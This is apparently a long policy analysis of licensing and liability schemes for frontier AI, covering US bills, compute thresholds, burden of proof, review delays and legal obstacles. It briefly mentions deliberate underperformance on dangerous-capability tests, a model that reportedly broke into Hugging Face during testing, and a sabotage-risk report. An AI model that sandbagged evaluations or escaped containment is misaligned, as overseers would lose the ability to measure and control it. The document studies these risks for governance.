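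AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how catastrophe bonds could transfer some of the risk to private investors. The investors receive a high rate of interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. These bonds might add billions of dollars of cover for a cyberattack.

All these schemes depend on a liability rule. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that if a company doesn't owe damages for a harm, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge for the risk. A state that required insurance while protecting developers from lawsuits would get cheap policies and little extra safety.

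### Whether heavy liability has halted other industries

Companies that made nuclear reactors, childhood vaccines and light aircraft all warned that lawsuits could drive them out of business. Liability pushed some companies out but ended none of these industries, and Congress responded each time by limiting what victims could claim. This history suggests that if liability seriously threatened frontier AI, legislators who wanted the technology might reduce the liability instead of accepting a pause.

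#### Nuclear power

Congress limited the liability of nuclear operators in 1957, before the industry was established. Private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for a plant, and reactor companies said they would not proceed without protection. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's share with an industry pool. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. After a major accident, operators give up their usual legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The pool has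 never had to pay. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost insurers about $71 million, well within the private cover.

American utilities canceled more than 100 reactor orders, most of them in the 1970s and 1980s, and ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. Liability is a poor explanation, because the cap on it applied throughout. Construction costs and interest rates had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and regulators had tightened the safety rules. There is better evidence that liability can deter companies from 1957, when they refused to start without a cap, though they had a reason to exaggerate because they were asking Congress for one.

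#### Childhood vaccines

Liability had a clearer effect on the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court recounted that families filed nine lawsuits against the vaccine's manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses.

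Many of the lawsuits blamed the vaccine for permanent brain damage, a link that later research did not confirm. The companies were therefore withdrawing partly because of claims over harm they had probably not caused. They also earned little from each dose, while everyone protected from infection by vaccination benefited. Ramakrishnan's objection about lost benefits is most persuasive for this kind of product.

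The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sent most claims to a federal compensation program, which doesn't require proof of fault. A tax on vaccines, now 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, pays for it. The program has awarded more than $5 billion since 1988, but it limits compensation for a death to $250,000. People can still sue after going through the program, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz* that they can't sue over a vaccine's design.

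Manufacturers went on to introduce many new childhood vaccines. However, low profits had been driving companies out of the business since the 1960s, and limiting liability did not solve that problem. Several routine vaccines ran short again in 2001 and 2002, after Wyeth stopped making tetanus vaccines. Lawsuits explain the crisis of the mid-1980s much better than they explain the small number of manufacturers.

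#### Light aircraft

American manufacturers delivered 17,811 general aviation aircraft, mostly small private planes, in 1978 and 928 in 1994. They blamed the decline on lawsuits, often over planes that had been flying for decades. Cessna, the best-known manufacturer, stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986, and its chairman promised to resume if Congress changed the law.

The timing suggests that liability was only part of the cause. Deliveries had already fallen to 4,266 by 1982, which accounts for about 80% of the whole decline. Those were years of recession, expensive fuel and very high interest rates, and buyers could choose from thousands of well-maintained used planes. Lawsuits probably did more to prevent a recovery after the recession, because the price of each new plane had to cover a share of the legal costs of all the old ones.

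The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against a manufacturer over a plane or part more than 18 years old, but it did not cap damages. Cessna kept its promise and was delivering small piston planes again by 1997. Total deliveries reached 2,816 in 2000, helped by a strong economy, and peaked at 3,279 in 2007, which was less than a fifth of the 1978 figure.

Frontier developers don't yet have decades of old products to defend. Their closest equivalent is old open-weight models, and the ARCH Act's five-year limit for those models protects developers sooner than Congress protected the makers of small planes.

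## How a license to train or release a model would work

Licensing requires officials to choose which models to examine, what evidence to demand and how much risk to accept, but it does not depend on what a company can pay. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, published model legislation for Congress that covers these choices, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act would give officials many of the powers that pause campaigners want, although the Center was not campaigning for a pause.

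The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a section-by-section commentary, the agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years. This would reduce conflicts of interest but also exclude many of the people best able to judge an application. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) points out that most experts in machine learning work for companies or universities. It also considers two existing departments that could house a licensing office: Commerce, which runs export controls on advanced chips, and Energy, which has supercomputers and guards nuclear secrets.

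### Which models need a permit

The Center's bill puts models into four tiers:

- **Low concern:** training takes less than 10^24 operations, and the developer has no duties.
- **Medium concern:** training takes at least 10^24 operations, and the developer must register its plans and test the model every month.
- **High concern:** the model has an ability that could pose a major security risk, or it is at or near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
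- **Extremely high concern:** the agency would define this tier within 12 months and set conditions for release within 30.

Suppose a company registers a medium-concern model for writing software. It must state the model's purpose, where it will be trained and the most computation it will use. In the fourth month, the model scores 82% on one of the official tests of dangerous abilities. The limit is 80%, so the company must stop training and report the score, and the model moves up a tier. A company might be tempted to avoid this by making its model do badly on the test. The bill makes that a misdemeanor, which Mowshowitz thinks is too lenient for what amounts to lying on an application.

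Under the Center's proposal, a high-concern model would need four permits, covering the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. In a similar system that Smith describes, Microsoft would get a license for its data center, and OpenAI would get one to train a model there and apply again before offering the model to customers. Smith's example has no equivalent of the Center's permit for weights, which anyone who kept a copy of a dangerous model would need even if they never released it. Systems that existed before the law took effect would be exempt.

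Developers of specialized systems could use a fast track, with a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generators. Mowshowitz objects that a system's abilities matter more than its purpose. A bank might build a fraud detector on a general model that could also write software for breaking into banks. One of his readers, Jules Robins, adds that even a narrow task such as predicting supply and demand may require a model with a broad understanding of the world.

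### What the developer submits

To get a training permit, the company describes the upper limit of the abilities it intends the model to have and explains why a model with those abilities would be safe. It also submits a schedule, a compute budget, plans for preventing theft and containing the model, and a theory of how the model's abilities will develop during training. Suppose the company predicts that the finished model will find half the flaws in a set of test programs. If the model finds nearly all of them a third of the way through training, the theory was wrong, and the company must follow its plan for surprises, which could mean halting the run and telling the government.

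The deployment application covers what happens once other people use the model. The company must give evidence that the model is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably behaves as intended under plausible conditions. It must also show how it would trace harmful use, watch for problems and shut the model down. Officials consider whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, spread by itself or speed up AI research.

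Officials then score the application. They give credit for the plans, for insurance, and for the company's resources, reputation and record of predicting what its models can do. The bill lets the agency set the passing score. If the agency only added up the points, a company could make up for a weak shutdown plan with excellent protection against theft, even though that protection would not help once the model was misbehaving. A minimum score for each item would prevent this. Mowshowitz would replace more of the scoring with fixed requirements, partly because a company could spend heavily preparing to train without knowing what would get it approved. Officials could also use a vague factor such as reputation to reject a company they disliked.

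### Decision and appeal

A randomly chosen panel of three officials, with help from outside technical experts, has 60 days to decide on an application. The panel can approve it, reject it, ask for changes or attach conditions such as an independent audit, a limit on computation or compulsory insurance. The bill allows for the fact that the agency may be too busy to meet the deadline.

The bill gives the panel no single test of acceptable risk. Later proposals come closer to one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, sets a standard for auditors under which a model's benefits must outweigh its risks. Aguirre would instead set a ceiling on risk for licenses. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model would probably save 50,000 lives through better medicines but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills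 a million people. It passes the first test because the expected loss is 1,000 lives, but it would fail a ceiling of, say, a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a catastrophe.

A company that loses before the panel can go to an appeals board, which may review the whole application from scratch, and then to court. Mowshowitz thinks this is the wrong priority, because criminal courts give defendants extra chances on the grounds that convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, whereas the worse mistake in licensing is approving a catastrophic model. Robins notes that a second official at the agency could challenge its head for not being cautious enough, which partly answers the objection.

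The penalties give a developer that expects to be refused a permit, but intends to go ahead anyway, a reason not to apply. Training a high-concern model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while improving such a model without ever applying is a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year.

### Renewal, revocation and emergencies

A permit covers a particular model, set of hardware or group of users. If the company substantially changes any of these, it has to apply again. For example, a company with permission to offer a model to 200 research laboratories would need a new permit to offer it to the public.

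The president could also declare an AI emergency for up to a year without a vote in Congress, but would need Congress to agree to extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, restrict access to hardware, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium. The law would thus allow a pause, but a president who opposed one could decline to declare an emergency.

Aguirre describes a way to build license renewal into the hardware. A chip would perform a set amount of computation and then stop until it received new permission from an official "governor". Withholding permission would soon stop the model, without a raid on the data center. But this would work only on chips with the feature, so someone who had copied the weights to older hardware could keep running the model.

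### Lighter and stricter versions

A year later, the Center published a lighter bill, the Responsible AI Act. The Center for AI Policy (2025) describes a deployment permit for the largest general-purpose systems but no permits for hardware, training or possession of weights. Minimum security standards for data centers partly replace the hardware permit, and the Center's *Model Legislation* (2025) still lists hardware monitoring among the main policies. Private auditors would examine a developer, and a federal office would then review their work and could demand more safeguards before granting the permit. The bill keeps emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties. It appears to drop the 2024 bill's strict liability, since the announcement refers instead to a standard of care.

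Dropping the training permit matters because, as Smith argues, a rule that applies only at deployment misses risks during training. If foreign spies steal the weights from a poorly protected data center in March, refusing a deployment license in June won't stop them from using their copy. Officials can make a deployment license depend on how the company trained the model, which gives the company a reason to be careful from the start. But the threat of refusal is weaker for a company that plans to use the model only in-house.

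The new bill also exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. If the limit applied to each model, Grok 4 would have been exempt even though it was among the most capable models of its time. If it applied to a developer's total spending on training, xAI would probably have needed a permit.

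Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a looser system in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a short outline rather than a bill. An independent body would license companies that develop models like GPT-4 or systems for risky uses such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. These conditions concern the company's procedures rather than the danger of a particular model. A company that tested carefully and found that its model could design a virus would still meet the testing condition, and the outline does not explicitly require officials to refuse the license.

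Obernolte's bill would license auditors rather than models. Before building or running a frontier model, a large developer would have to register by filing a statement of its ownership and contact details and paying a fee. The Commerce Department would license independent organizations to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It could revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

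Aguirre's scheme is stricter at the top and lighter at the bottom. It depends on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence:

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
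| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that risk is below an official limit, plus controls such as a permanent kill switch |
| Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre classifies GPT-4 as general but not autonomous or expert, so training it would not require permission. An agent that matched human experts across many fields and worked without supervision would need approval before both training and deployment. National authorities would have to approve the agent in each country where people could use it, so a developer selling in 30 countries could need 30 approvals. The prohibition in the last row would stay in force until countries agreed to lift it.

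The duties before training depend on abilities that a developer can measure only afterward. Suppose a company registers a model that it expects to be general and expert but passive, and halfway through training the model turns out to plan and carry out long tasks. The company should have had its safety plan approved before it started. A regulator could address this problem by requiring tests during training, as the Center does for medium-concern models, or by placing every large run in the stricter tier from the start.

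### What the compute thresholds would catch today

A threshold of 10^25 operations catches far more than the current frontier. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a model from 2023 is already above it. So is the largest version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, from 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

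Epoch AI's list of 33 models above this level included many that newer systems have overtaken. The threshold also misses some strong models. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that competed with leading American models at the end of 2024, was trained with roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Center's threshold of 10^24 would have covered it.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would no longer cover GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but it would still cover Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 5 × 10^26. Developers rarely publish their figures, but the newest models from the leading American companies are probably above this threshold too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 45 to 148 models will have crossed it by the end of 2028.

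The practical effect of the 10^27 threshold has changed the most. When Aguirre proposed it in March 2025, no one had trained a model with that much computation. Four months later, Grok 4 was within a factor of two of it. Epoch AI has found that the computation used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's total, the largest run would pass 10^27 around the start of 2026 and reach about 4 × 10^27 by the end of that year. This extrapolation suggests that a cap meant to leave room above existing models would now prohibit companies from training another model as large as their biggest.

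Regulators could avoid some of this drift by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold of one tenth of that run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the number of applications manageable, but a model dangerous enough to need a license this year might not need one next year, only because someone had completed a larger training run.

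In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy suggested another adjustment, counting "effective compute" to account for better training methods. If a new method gave the same abilities for a tenth of the computation, a run of 10^25 operations using it would count as 10^26. Officials would have to measure the improvement, and companies might keep their best methods secret. Congress would also have to let officials tighten the rule. Obernolte's bill lets them raise its 10^26 threshold but not lower it.

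### Why approval suits medicines better than models

People who propose licensing for AI often compare it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product and can block the product based on the results. These two powers strengthen each other, because a company that needs approval has good reason to run the tests properly. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to keep the regulator's trust for the next application.

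Drug approval works partly because a drug is easy to define. Every pill contains the same molecule, so a regulator can combine results from thousands of patients. Doctors also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

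Three thousand harmless conversations with an AI model don't show that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The testers may not have thought of the dangerous request, and the model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that American regulators ran on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008. Those tests missed the crisis because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

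A model can also do harm before its developer asks to release it. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing it, so a license required only for release would have come too late. Theft is another risk. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and few people would want to steal it, but someone who steals the weights of a rejected model can use it the same day. These risks are a strong argument for requiring approval before training, but at that stage officials have no finished model to test and have to rely on the developer's predictions.

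Enforcement is hard even for drug regulators. Companies made 85 commitments to further study medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, but had fulfilled only 26 of them five years later. Financial regulators watch banks more closely, but they need many staff to do it, and American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Regulators of frontier AI would have one advantage, because large training runs need so much computing power that data-center operators can often detect them.

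Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect products and remove them from sale. A general requirement for approval before sale followed about three decades later, as testing methods improved. They suggest that regulators could learn what to measure in AI through lighter rules, such as incident reporting, but recognize that the worst accidents might leave no chance to apply what was learned.

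### Changes after approval and open weights

An AI developer can change what a licensed model does more easily than a drug company can change what an approved drug does. The developer can fine-tune the model, let it use new software or give it more time to work on each problem. Requiring a new license for every change would overwhelm the licensing office with trivial applications, but if no change required one, the model in use would soon differ from the one the office had licensed.

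The Center's 2024 bill requires a new training permit when a developer adds features that its original application did not include, but the meaning of "feature" is unclear. Mowshowitz tried the clause on Google's Gemini model, and the result suggested that even a button for clearing the chat history might count, while making the model faster might not. The added speed would matter more for safety, because a model that worked ten times as fast could try ten times as many ways into a computer network before anyone noticed.

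Obernolte's bill counts later training toward its compute threshold, as California's law does, but this does not cover gains from the surrounding software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that models are a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. For example, a customer might connect an approved chemistry model to an approved planning model and a laboratory robot. The combination could be dangerous even if each model was safe when tested separately.

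Revoking the license for an open-weight model doesn't bring back the copies people have downloaded. By Mowshowitz's count, such a model would fail at least five of the eight considerations in the Center's deployment test, including the plan to monitor the model and shut it down. The bill nevertheless forbids automatic rejection of open-weight models and directs officials to consider the benefits of open development. He finds this incoherent for a model dangerous enough to need a permit, since the developer can't meet the conditions that make the permit useful.

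Aguirre would not exempt open models. Officials would assume users will remove any safeguards they can, so the developer would have to prove the model was safe without them. Under Obernolte's bill, releasing a model's weights could count as a "substantial modification". In that case, the developer would have to publish a new report by the time of release, even if it had been selling access to the same model for months.

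### Legal obstacles in the United States

A president could not create the Center's full licensing system by executive order. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorization for decisions of great economic and political importance. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) looks for powers that the government could already use, including over hardware. The Trump administration used one such power in June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, despite the disclaimer in that month's executive order.

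The 2024 bill declares that Congress intends to give the agency broad authority, which would probably answer the objection from *West Virginia v. EPA*. It also makes it hard for judges to overturn a rule that tightens the system. They would need clear and convincing evidence that the agency had exceeded its authority or that weakening the rule would pose no major security risk. If the agency lowered a compute threshold from 10^24 to 10^23, a company challenging the change might have to prove that models between those two levels were harmless.

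Congress would also have weak control over the agency's rules. It can vote to cancel a rule, and an agency normally can't issue substantially the same rule again. Under the bill, changing one important number by 20% would make the rule different enough to reissue. The agency could replace a canceled threshold of 10^24 with a stricter one of 8 × 10^23. Mowshowitz supports most of the bill but would delete this clause.

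Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that stops people from speaking or publishing without official permission, and American courts rarely allow one. His objection depends on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place, so the ruling is not binding.

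The case for treating model weights as speech is weaker than the case for source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was not ready, at that early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A developer would have a stronger free-speech claim against a license to publish open weights than against a training license, because training a model in a closed data center communicates nothing to the public. The claim against a publication license would be especially strong if officials judged the opinions or information in the model's answers.

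If a court found that a license restrained speech, the Center's procedures would be hard to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film and bear the burden of proof there. The Center's bill gives the agency 60 days and leaves it to the company to appeal. Scoring an applicant's reputation would be another weak point. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down a permit system for newspaper boxes because it gave the mayor too much freedom to refuse permits. Precise safety requirements would be easier to defend, but a company could also more easily satisfy them on paper while ignoring their purpose.

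Due process is a smaller obstacle. The Constitution requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's property, and courts often treat an existing license as property. A company that has never had a license has a weaker claim, particularly if the law leaves the decision to officials' discretion. The closest precedent for an emergency suspension may be *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which New York suspended a horse trainer after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed the state to act before holding a hearing but required a prompt one afterward. An AI agency could probably suspend a license immediately on the same terms. If it also seized the model's weights, the government might have to pay for them, and a frontier model can be worth billions of dollars.

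## When a licensing rule amounts to a pause

Even if a licensing law survived in court, the office running it might never approve a frontier model, or it might approve every one and do little more than keep records. The outcome depends on what developers have to prove, who loses when the evidence is unclear, and what happens if officials miss a deadline. It also depends on how long a review takes and whether developers need permission to train a model or only to release it.

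### What the developer has to prove

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Josh Hawley's Senate bill, sets a very low bar. A developer could not deploy an advanced model without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program and handing over information, but the model would not have to reach a particular score. If a model turned out to be good at designing viruses, the government would learn of it, but the developer could still release the model.

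PauseAI would let developers train models more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed". If that means certainty, no developer could ever meet the condition, and neither could the maker of a bridge or a vaccine. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability that something will happen, with a reason to believe that figure. By that definition, PauseAI's condition would limit risk, but PauseAI doesn't say how much risk it would allow.

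Absolute language of this kind has also come from the White House. According to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. The White House later appeared to soften that position.

Nuclear regulators set limits of the sort Aguirre has in mind. As *Affirmative safety* (2024) explains, the designer of an American reactor must show that its core can be expected to suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. This limit allows for some accidents, since a country with 100 reactors that only just met it would expect one damaged core per century.

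Engineers can check a reactor against the 10,000-year limit by calculating from the failure rates of its parts, without having to watch it for that long. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its backup generators all fail in one in 1,000 of those outages. It would be without power once in 20,000 years, which is within the limit. The calculation can still be badly wrong, as the government's overoptimistic estimate in the 1970s was.

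### Whether any developer could pass in 2026

AI developers have no table of failure rates. They can't just multiply the chances of separate safeguards failing, because a model that gets past one may get past the next by the same method. They also can't wait for a track record, because showing with 95% confidence that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe.

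The developer of a weak model can more easily argue that it is safe, because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. By 2026 the argument that a model lacked the ability had stopped working for hacking, because models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

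A developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards will hold. OpenAI's safeguards failed when a model it was testing broke into Hugging Face. Suppose OpenAI had claimed beforehand that each model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out during tests. If it tested 20 models in a year, the chance of at least one breakout would have been about 2%. The incident wouldn't disprove the claim, but it would give an official good reason to doubt it.

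In February 2026, Anthropic published something fairly close to a safety case, a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. That conclusion is reasoned, but it doesn't include a number that an official could compare with a limit. Such numbers may not be available. AIGI, a research group at Oxford University, recommends numerical estimates where possible but warns that for some AI risks the error bars are unacceptably large (AIGI 2025). The British government's AI safety institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

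No current developer could meet PauseAI's condition if it means certainty. If it means a limit on risk, whether a developer could meet it depends on how low the limit is. A developer might persuade officials that a model had less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, but the evidence above would not support a figure as low as the one for reactors. If the limit were as low as that for reactors, licensing would in effect pause the strongest models, while weaker ones could still qualify.

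### Unclear evidence and silent officials

Whether a model gets a license can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Experts estimate a model's risk at 1 in 50,000 but think it could be as high as 1 in 500 or as low as 1 in 5 million. If the developer has to prove that the risk is below the limit, the model is blocked, because the developer can't rule out 1 in 500. If officials have to prove that the risk is above the limit, the model is allowed, because they can't rule out 1 in 5 million.

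*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes this disagreement among people who favor strict rules. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, which assumes that the government will have to make the case. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". With error bars as wide as those in the example, a regulator taking the second approach would refuse nearly everything near the frontier.

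A licensing rule's effect also depends on what happens when the regulator doesn't respond. The draft treaty published with If Anyone Builds It, a book by MIRI's leaders, requires governments to notify an international agency before a training run that the treaty monitors but doesn't ban. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. But the agency can extend the deadline any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time. It could therefore hold up a run by sending a notice each month until the government won an appeal to the agency's director or council. The council could also allow exceptions to the ban on larger runs, for example for medical technology, by a two-thirds vote.

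American drug law uses both defaults. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. If every reviewer went on strike for six months, new trials could still begin, but no new drugs would be approved for sale.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a lab takes four months to produce each model and starts on the next as soon as it finishes. If officials take two months to review each model before release, the lab can work on the next one in the meantime. Customers get the first three models in months 6, 10 and 14 instead of months 4, 8 and 12. Every release is two months late, but the lab still produces three models a year.

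Now suppose the same review must end before the next training run may start. The lab finishes a model in month 4, waits until month 6 and finishes the next in month 10. It produces a generation every six months, or two a year. If a generation takes c months and a review takes r months, the number of generations a year is:

12 ÷ c, if the review delays only release

12 ÷ (c + r), if the review delays the next training run

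The gap created by the delay grows over time. If each generation doubled performance on some measure, three years would bring nine doublings (a 512-fold improvement) without the delay and six (a 64-fold improvement) with it.

The lab could recover some of the lost time by preparing for its next model during the review. If preparation takes up one of its four months, the cycle would take five months and the lab would produce 2.4 generations a year. If it could apply two months before finishing the previous model, it would lose no time, but officials would have to judge its plans without seeing how that model turned out. A lab might also attempt a bigger jump with each permitted run. Progress would then slow by less than the drop in the number of generations, and each new model would be harder to predict.

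All of this assumes that a reviewer can start at once. Five such labs would submit 15 models a year, but a single panel that spent two months on each could decide only six, so the queue would grow by nine applications a year. Three panels could keep up. In this case, the law would cause a short delay if the budget covered two extra panels, and an ever-longer one if it didn't.

### Drug and aircraft approval times

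The FDA's target for a standard new drug is ten months, after a two-month check that the application is complete. Castro puts the safety review of a new aircraft at five to nine years and argues that reviews at anything like that pace would not suit models that developers replace in months. The effect on a lab with a four-month cycle would depend on what the review held up:

| Length of review | Generations a year if it delays only release | Generations a year if it delays the next training run |
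|---|---|---|
| No review | 3 | 3 |
| 2 months | 3 | 2 |
| 12 months, as for a standard new drug | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 years, as for the quickest new aircraft | 3 | About 0.2 |

Neither industry works like the last column. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024 because it reviews many at once, and a company doesn't have to wait for one decision before developing another drug. Aircraft manufacturers build and fly test planes during certification, and they spend much of that time on their own engineering. Drug companies also spend years on trials before they apply, so the ten months leaves out most of the time regulation takes.

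Regulators can review a product faster when they consider it urgent. In December 2020, the FDA authorized Pfizer's Covid vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the company applied. But an AI office could not treat every application as an emergency, and every frontier developer would have an argument for being reviewed first.

Castro's comparison gives more reason to worry about customers than about development. If the review before release took five years, the public would be using models 15 generations behind the lab's newest.

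### Models that stay inside the company

Developers would still be using those 15 generations internally. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, and in May the licensing office refuses to allow its release. The weights stay in the company's data center, where its engineers can use them to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. Requiring a license for deployment doesn't prevent any of this unless the law counts in-house use as deployment.

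In-house use of AI models can greatly affect the pace of development. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If using an unreleased model shortened a lab's development cycle from four months to three, the lab would produce four generations of models a year instead of three, and it might not release any of them to the public.

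A refusal would still hurt the company. Sales help pay for computing power, and investors might not fund another training run if the last model had earned nothing. Repeated refusals could therefore slow training indirectly. They would probably affect a company that sells little besides AI, such as Anthropic, more than they would affect Google, which could pay for training with its advertising revenue.

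A law can close this gap by requiring permission before training or by covering in-house use. The permit for possessing weights that the Center for AI Policy proposed in 2024 would have covered in-house use. The Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, in the second of its risk tiers. Under Aguirre's version of the scheme, OpenAI could therefore have trained o3 without a safety case. Whether it could then have used the model in-house would depend on the definition of deployment.

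### Reactor licensing after the 1970s

Weil's remark that strict regulation stifled nuclear power is easier to test against the record of license applications. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no operating licenses for about a year, but about 50 more reactors came into service by 1996. Outright refusals were very rare. In 1984, a licensing board refused an operating license for the first time, to a plant at Byron, Illinois, and the plant got one about a year later.

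Delays and changing requirements did more damage than refusals. Regulators ordered changes to plants already under construction, and utilities paid interest while they rebuilt. A utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 12% would have owed another $240 million in interest for each year of delay. Licensing therefore caused some of the rise in construction costs, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in this period.

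Utilities also needed one permit to build a plant and another to run it. Long Island's utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant. In 1983, before the plant was finished, the county government concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. In 1989 the utility agreed to close Shoreham, which had never operated commercially. An AI developer that needed a license only for release would run a similar risk, since it would have paid for training before learning whether it could release the model. That risk might discourage some training runs that the law allowed.

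Licensing can't be the whole explanation for the industry's decline, because utilities never finished most of the reactors that were licensed later. Between 2012 and 2018, the commission approved the construction and operation of 14 new reactors under a system that combined the two permits. By 2024, utilities had finished only two of them, in Georgia, at more than twice the original budget. Another utility abandoned two half-built reactors in South Carolina in 2017, and construction never began on the other ten. Natural gas had become cheap and electricity demand was barely growing.

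California came closer to PauseAI's approach with a 1976 law that bars new nuclear plants in the state until its energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The commission found in 1978 that no such method existed, and the ban is still in force. A utility can't meet this condition by designing a safer plant, because the condition depends on someone else solving the problem of waste disposal. An AI license that required a general solution to alignment would put a small developer in the same position.

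The law amounts to a pause, but for decades it probably prevented very little. Plants already under construction could continue, and four of their reactors opened in the 1980s. San Diego's utility dropped its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after failing to win an exemption, but a long gap in reactor orders across the country began at about the same time. The law probably made more difference from 2007 to 2009, when companies applied to build more than two dozen reactors elsewhere in the country and none in California. Similarly, an AI license that nobody could obtain would have its full effect only while companies wanted to build frontier AI, as they do now.

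### A disguised ban or a license to race

Castro comes close to calling a requirement for approval before release a ban. He argues that the answer to AI's risks is not to "indefinitely suppress AI capabilities" or to permanently require government permission for development. He worries most about politics, and thinks Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could have held up every model the company wanted to release.

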